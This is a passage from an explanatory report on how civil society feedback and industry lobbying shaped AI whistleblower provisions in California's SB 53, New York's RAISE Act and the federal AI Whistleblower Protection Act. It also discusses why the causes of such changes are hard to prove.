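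The charity can't close much of the gap by growing, because the spending test caps any charity's lobbying at $1 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly twice that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some advocates set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization, which can lobby without a cap, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

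Organizations with larger budgets can hire more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. A small charity may have one person to follow Congress and several states, and that person can't attend every meeting where a bill might change.

The spending figures cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they don't show that companies are fighting whistleblower protections. Anthropic's lobbying included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. In federal disclosure reports, companies list the issues and bills they lobbied on but don't have to specify which side they took.

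Harris told the Senate he had seen industry lobbyists in California, sometimes working through industry groups, ask legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into a suggestion. He also said civil society groups sponsoring bold bills were told to weaken them, sometimes over many rounds. Harris worked with one of those groups. His account is hard to check because he didn't name a bill or a company.

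SB 53 provides that large developers "shall" give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers. If the bill had used "may" instead, companies could have chosen not to, and a supporter who read only a summary might not have noticed the change. Advocates therefore need to read every new version of a bill, including any released the night before the vote.

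## What has civil society feedback changed?

Civil society groups have helped put whistleblower protections into AI bills, but very little proof shows that a particular comment changed a particular clause. Encode and two other groups sponsored California's SB 53, which became law with a whistleblower section. But the most visible edits to such sections narrowed California's and removed New York's.

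It's much harder to show that a group's request caused a change to a bill than to show that the two match, because several people may have asked for the same thing and legislators seldom explain their drafting. A group can usually document what it asked for, and anyone can compare two versions of the bill.

### Comments on California's expert report

The experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked to study frontier AI published a draft report in March 2025. On April 8, Bullock and Arnold, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, sent comments in a personal capacity. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), asked for three changes and supplied wording for each. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17.

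| What Bullock and Arnold asked for | What the final report contains |
|---|---|
| Don't imply that a danger must also break company policy, and cite the "substantial and specific danger" standard | It still refers to actions that pose a risk "and violate company policies", and doesn't cite the standard |
| Describe section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code | No mention of the section |
| Recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI reports | It favors a clear and safe reporting process, but doesn't recommend a hotline or office |

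The hotline request does not appear to have changed the final report. One long sentence in the report, about how a clear process can help whistleblowers and also protect trade secrets, matches the suggested wording exactly, but Bullock and Arnold quote the start of that sentence from the draft. They evidently kept the experts' sentence and proposed adding two more after it, which the experts didn't use.

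The hardest omission to defend is California's whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5, which covers both public and private employees. Bommasani and colleagues note that commenters wanted more on how whistleblower protections relate to existing ones, so they had seen this point or one very like it. Their paragraph on existing law still says only that protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that some public-sector rules may reach companies that sell AI to the government. They write that they disagree with many of the critiques, but disagreement doesn't justify leaving out an existing law.

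The panel's list of revisions includes "whistleblower protections for non-employees", and its final text discusses whether to cover contractors. The text says that broader coverage could improve accountability, but that developers might have to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. It doesn't recommend either option, so the San Francisco Public Press overstated the panel's position when it reported that the panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

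Nobody outside the group can tell who prompted this revision. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The experts summarized them without names because their feedback form had promised privacy. More than 20 outside reviewers also read the draft, including Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the *Right to Warn* signatories, and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member. Any of these people could have raised the subject of contractors, although Bullock and Arnold's comments did not.

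The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the experts for treating weak whistleblower protection as a critical gap, but thought the protections they discussed fell short of international best practice.

### Did the expert report change SB 53?

There is unusually good evidence that the expert report influenced California's law in general. Few laws name the advice behind them, but the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *CA SB53* credit the working group with recommending "sound principles" for policy. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also said he had based it on the group's recommendations.

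Little of that credit applies to the whistleblower section, which is older than the final report. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in April, SB 53 already included protections for AI employees who disclosed "critical risks", and they cited the bill as a precedent for the experts to follow. Wiener therefore can't have got the idea of protecting such disclosures from their comments or from the final report, which appeared ten weeks later.

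The enacted law uses the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which is nearly the wording that Bullock and Arnold recommended. But New York and the federal government had put the phrase in statutes years earlier, and Illinois had done so months earlier. A legislative drafter could have taken it from any of them.

The experts probably helped whistleblowers more through their advice on transparency, the main theme of their report. SB 53's transparency duties gave every employee new violations to report under section 1102.5. If the report, which never mentions that section, helped persuade legislators to impose those duties, it also helped expand what the section covers.

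### How SB 53 lost its contractors

| Bill | Who could report a danger |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | Employees and contractors of large developers |
| SB 53 after the amendments of early September 2025 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

In a July analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) named Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Common Sense Media and other technology advocacy groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it.

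The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the tech industry, and Oakland Privacy both backed an early draft of the bill. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the draft's broad whistleblower provisions were part of the reason. Opponents objected strongly to those provisions in letters that the San Francisco Public Press obtained.

Amendments between September 2 and September 5 replaced dozens of lines. Contractors lost their protection. The signed bill also capped fines for catastrophic incidents at $1 million, down from $10 million, and no longer mentioned outside audits.

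The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in its analysis that these changes came so late that "some advocates may not have had time to update their positions". The analysis's list of supporters could therefore include groups that had endorsed a much broader bill. A legislator who saw the list before voting might have thought that whistleblower advocates were happy with the new wording, but the Signals Network later called the narrower scope concerning and Rosenberg was disappointed by it.

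The best evidence about why contractors were removed comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, who as a co-sponsor was in a good position to know. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm protected insiders could do to the companies' reputations and businesses. The text then changed in the direction the companies wanted. This is strong circumstantial evidence of industry influence, though Gandhi didn't identify a company that had asked to remove contractors.

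The other evidence is weaker. Wiener's staff acknowledged talking to TechNet, a trade group, before the vote, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill. Neither statement shows what anyone said about whistleblowers. Wiener had openly written to several AI companies to ask for suggestions after the experts published their final report, but their answers remain largely private.

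When the Public Press asked about the late changes, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details. When the newspaper asked who had taken part, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office, under an exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so.

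It's also possible that Wiener narrowed the bill mainly to get it past the governor. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 a year earlier, after 165 opponents on the industry side campaigned against it. Having lost that bill, Wiener might have cut a contested provision from this one before anyone demanded it. The committee's September analysis still listed the main industry groups as opponents, so if he narrowed the bill as part of a bargain with them, it hadn't visibly won their support.

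Still, without the sponsoring groups, Wiener might have dropped the whistleblower section completely, as happened in New York. A comparison of drafts can't show whether they had that effect.

### New York dropped its section before the vote

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act protected employees who reported dangers. Assemblymember Alex Bores proposed the bill on March 5, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. His accompanying memo listed four requirements for AI labs, including that they "not fire employees that flag risks".

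Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the section on May 12. Employees could tell their employer or the attorney general about activities they reasonably believed posed a substantial risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer that retaliated could owe up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the employee could ask a court for a temporary order.

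A month later, on June 12, both houses passed the bill without the section. The date comes from the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the law. Unlike Wiener, Bores gave a reason for the removal. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the section.

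Bores's reason for removing the section is fairly sound, because section 740 of the Labor Law already protected reports of danger, with no minimum number of victims. An engineer who thought a model might kill 20 people would have a claim under section 740, but probably not under the removed section.

The removal still took away an option for employees that Bores could have kept with a single sentence. Under section 740, employees usually have to tell a supervisor before writing to the attorney general. The deleted section, as Whistleblower Network News described it, let them go to either one.

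Bullock and Arnold had made a similar argument about redundancy to the California experts in April, but there's no sign that Bores got it from them. It could equally have come from his own staff, a labor lawyer or a company that wanted a shorter bill. After concerns about cost, legislators also cut the requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, so they may simply have been trying to make it easier to pass.

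Whistleblower advocates may not have fought very hard for the section. The Whistleblower Network News article ended by asking readers to write to Congress in support of a federal law, not to the New York legislators who were about to vote. That was a reasonable priority for a national group, but the state bill was much closer to passing in May 2025.

### The governor's rewrite

Industry lobbying had a more obvious effect on the RAISE Act six months later. By then, the bill no longer included the whistleblower section. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise unlimited money for elections, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped put millions of dollars into the fund.

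Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text taken largely from California's. Her version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the duty to report security incidents, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the bill on December 19. The final law does require incident reports.

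In this case, industry made a request, and a draft that granted it followed soon afterwards. That is about as good as the public evidence gets. But Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since matching rules are easier for companies to follow and for a governor to defend.

Her rewrite also gave advocates a chance to bring the employee protections back. They could have argued that if New York was copying California's SB 53, it should also copy that law's whistleblower section. If anyone made this argument, it failed. The day after the signing, the Tech Oversight Project praised New York for setting an example on AI safety.

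### Congress received support, then suggestions

In 2025, 22 groups sent Senator Bill Cassidy a letter that asked for action on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) more than for new wording. The passages that Senator Chuck Grassley's office published endorse the bill and propose no changes to it. The groups included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Government Accountability Project, the National Employment Law Project and several youth organizations. They argued that insiders had repeatedly warned about technology before regulators did, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

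Cassidy's committee has not visibly acted on the bill, so the letter didn't achieve its immediate aim. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed a defense bill amendment that was nearly identical to the AWPA, so its text was what the groups had asked for. But both senators had sponsored the AWPA since its introduction, before the letter, so it is hard to credit the letter with their persistence. The letter might have helped them persuade colleagues in private.

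The evidence that the OpenAI scandal influenced the AWPA is stronger. The scandal came before the bill, and when the office of Senator Grassley, the bill's sponsor, announced the groups' letter, it cited restrictive agreements as a reason for the bill and mentioned his 2024 letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements. A few former employees with documents probably did more to produce the AWPA than any later coalition.

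In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues sent Congress suggested amendments in statutory language. They published the amendments on July 15, three weeks after Grassley and Coons had filed theirs. The group's suggestions can't have affected the senators' text unless the group shared them privately before the senators filed.

A new bill in 2027 could provide a better test of whether feedback changes legislation. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the condition that someone must have failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. They call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, and suggest that it may have been "a benign drafting choice". If the next version omits the condition, they will have a fairly strong claim to have influenced the bill, because their request is specific, public and dated. Confirmation from a sponsor would make the claim stronger. A bill that only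 offered "stronger remedies" would be weaker evidence of their influence, because dozens of groups could claim credit for it.

### Why causes are so hard to prove

Much of the evidence is private. California's legislature doesn't publish who asks for a change to a bill, and many important conversations leave no written record. Some of this secrecy is useful, because a researcher at an AI company might send candid comments to a state panel only if the panel promises not to name her. But the same promise prevents anyone from checking whether the panel listened to her or to her employer.

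The people who know what the feedback changed have reasons to give a partial account. An advocacy group has donors to impress, so it may describe any welcome change as its own victory. A legislator may present a good idea as hers and blame a bad compromise on the end-of-session rush. Companies would rather not publicize that they weakened a safety bill.

Sometimes an outcome has too many possible causes to credit any one group. In late 2025, congressional leaders considered using the annual defense bill to block many state AI laws. Advocacy groups objected in letters to Congress, as did state legislators and dozens of state attorneys general, including Republicans. The final bill left the measure out, but Congress might have done the same without the letter from any one group, or even without any letters from advocacy groups.

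The effect of changing a bill can also be short-lived. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the U.S. attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The order pursued much of the same policy as the measure the groups had kept out of one bill.

Advocates can make their influence easier to check by publishing what they send, with the date and exact wording, as Bullock and Arnold did. Their comments show that the experts had two months' notice of section 1102.5 before leaving it out of the final report, so the omission looks less like an oversight.
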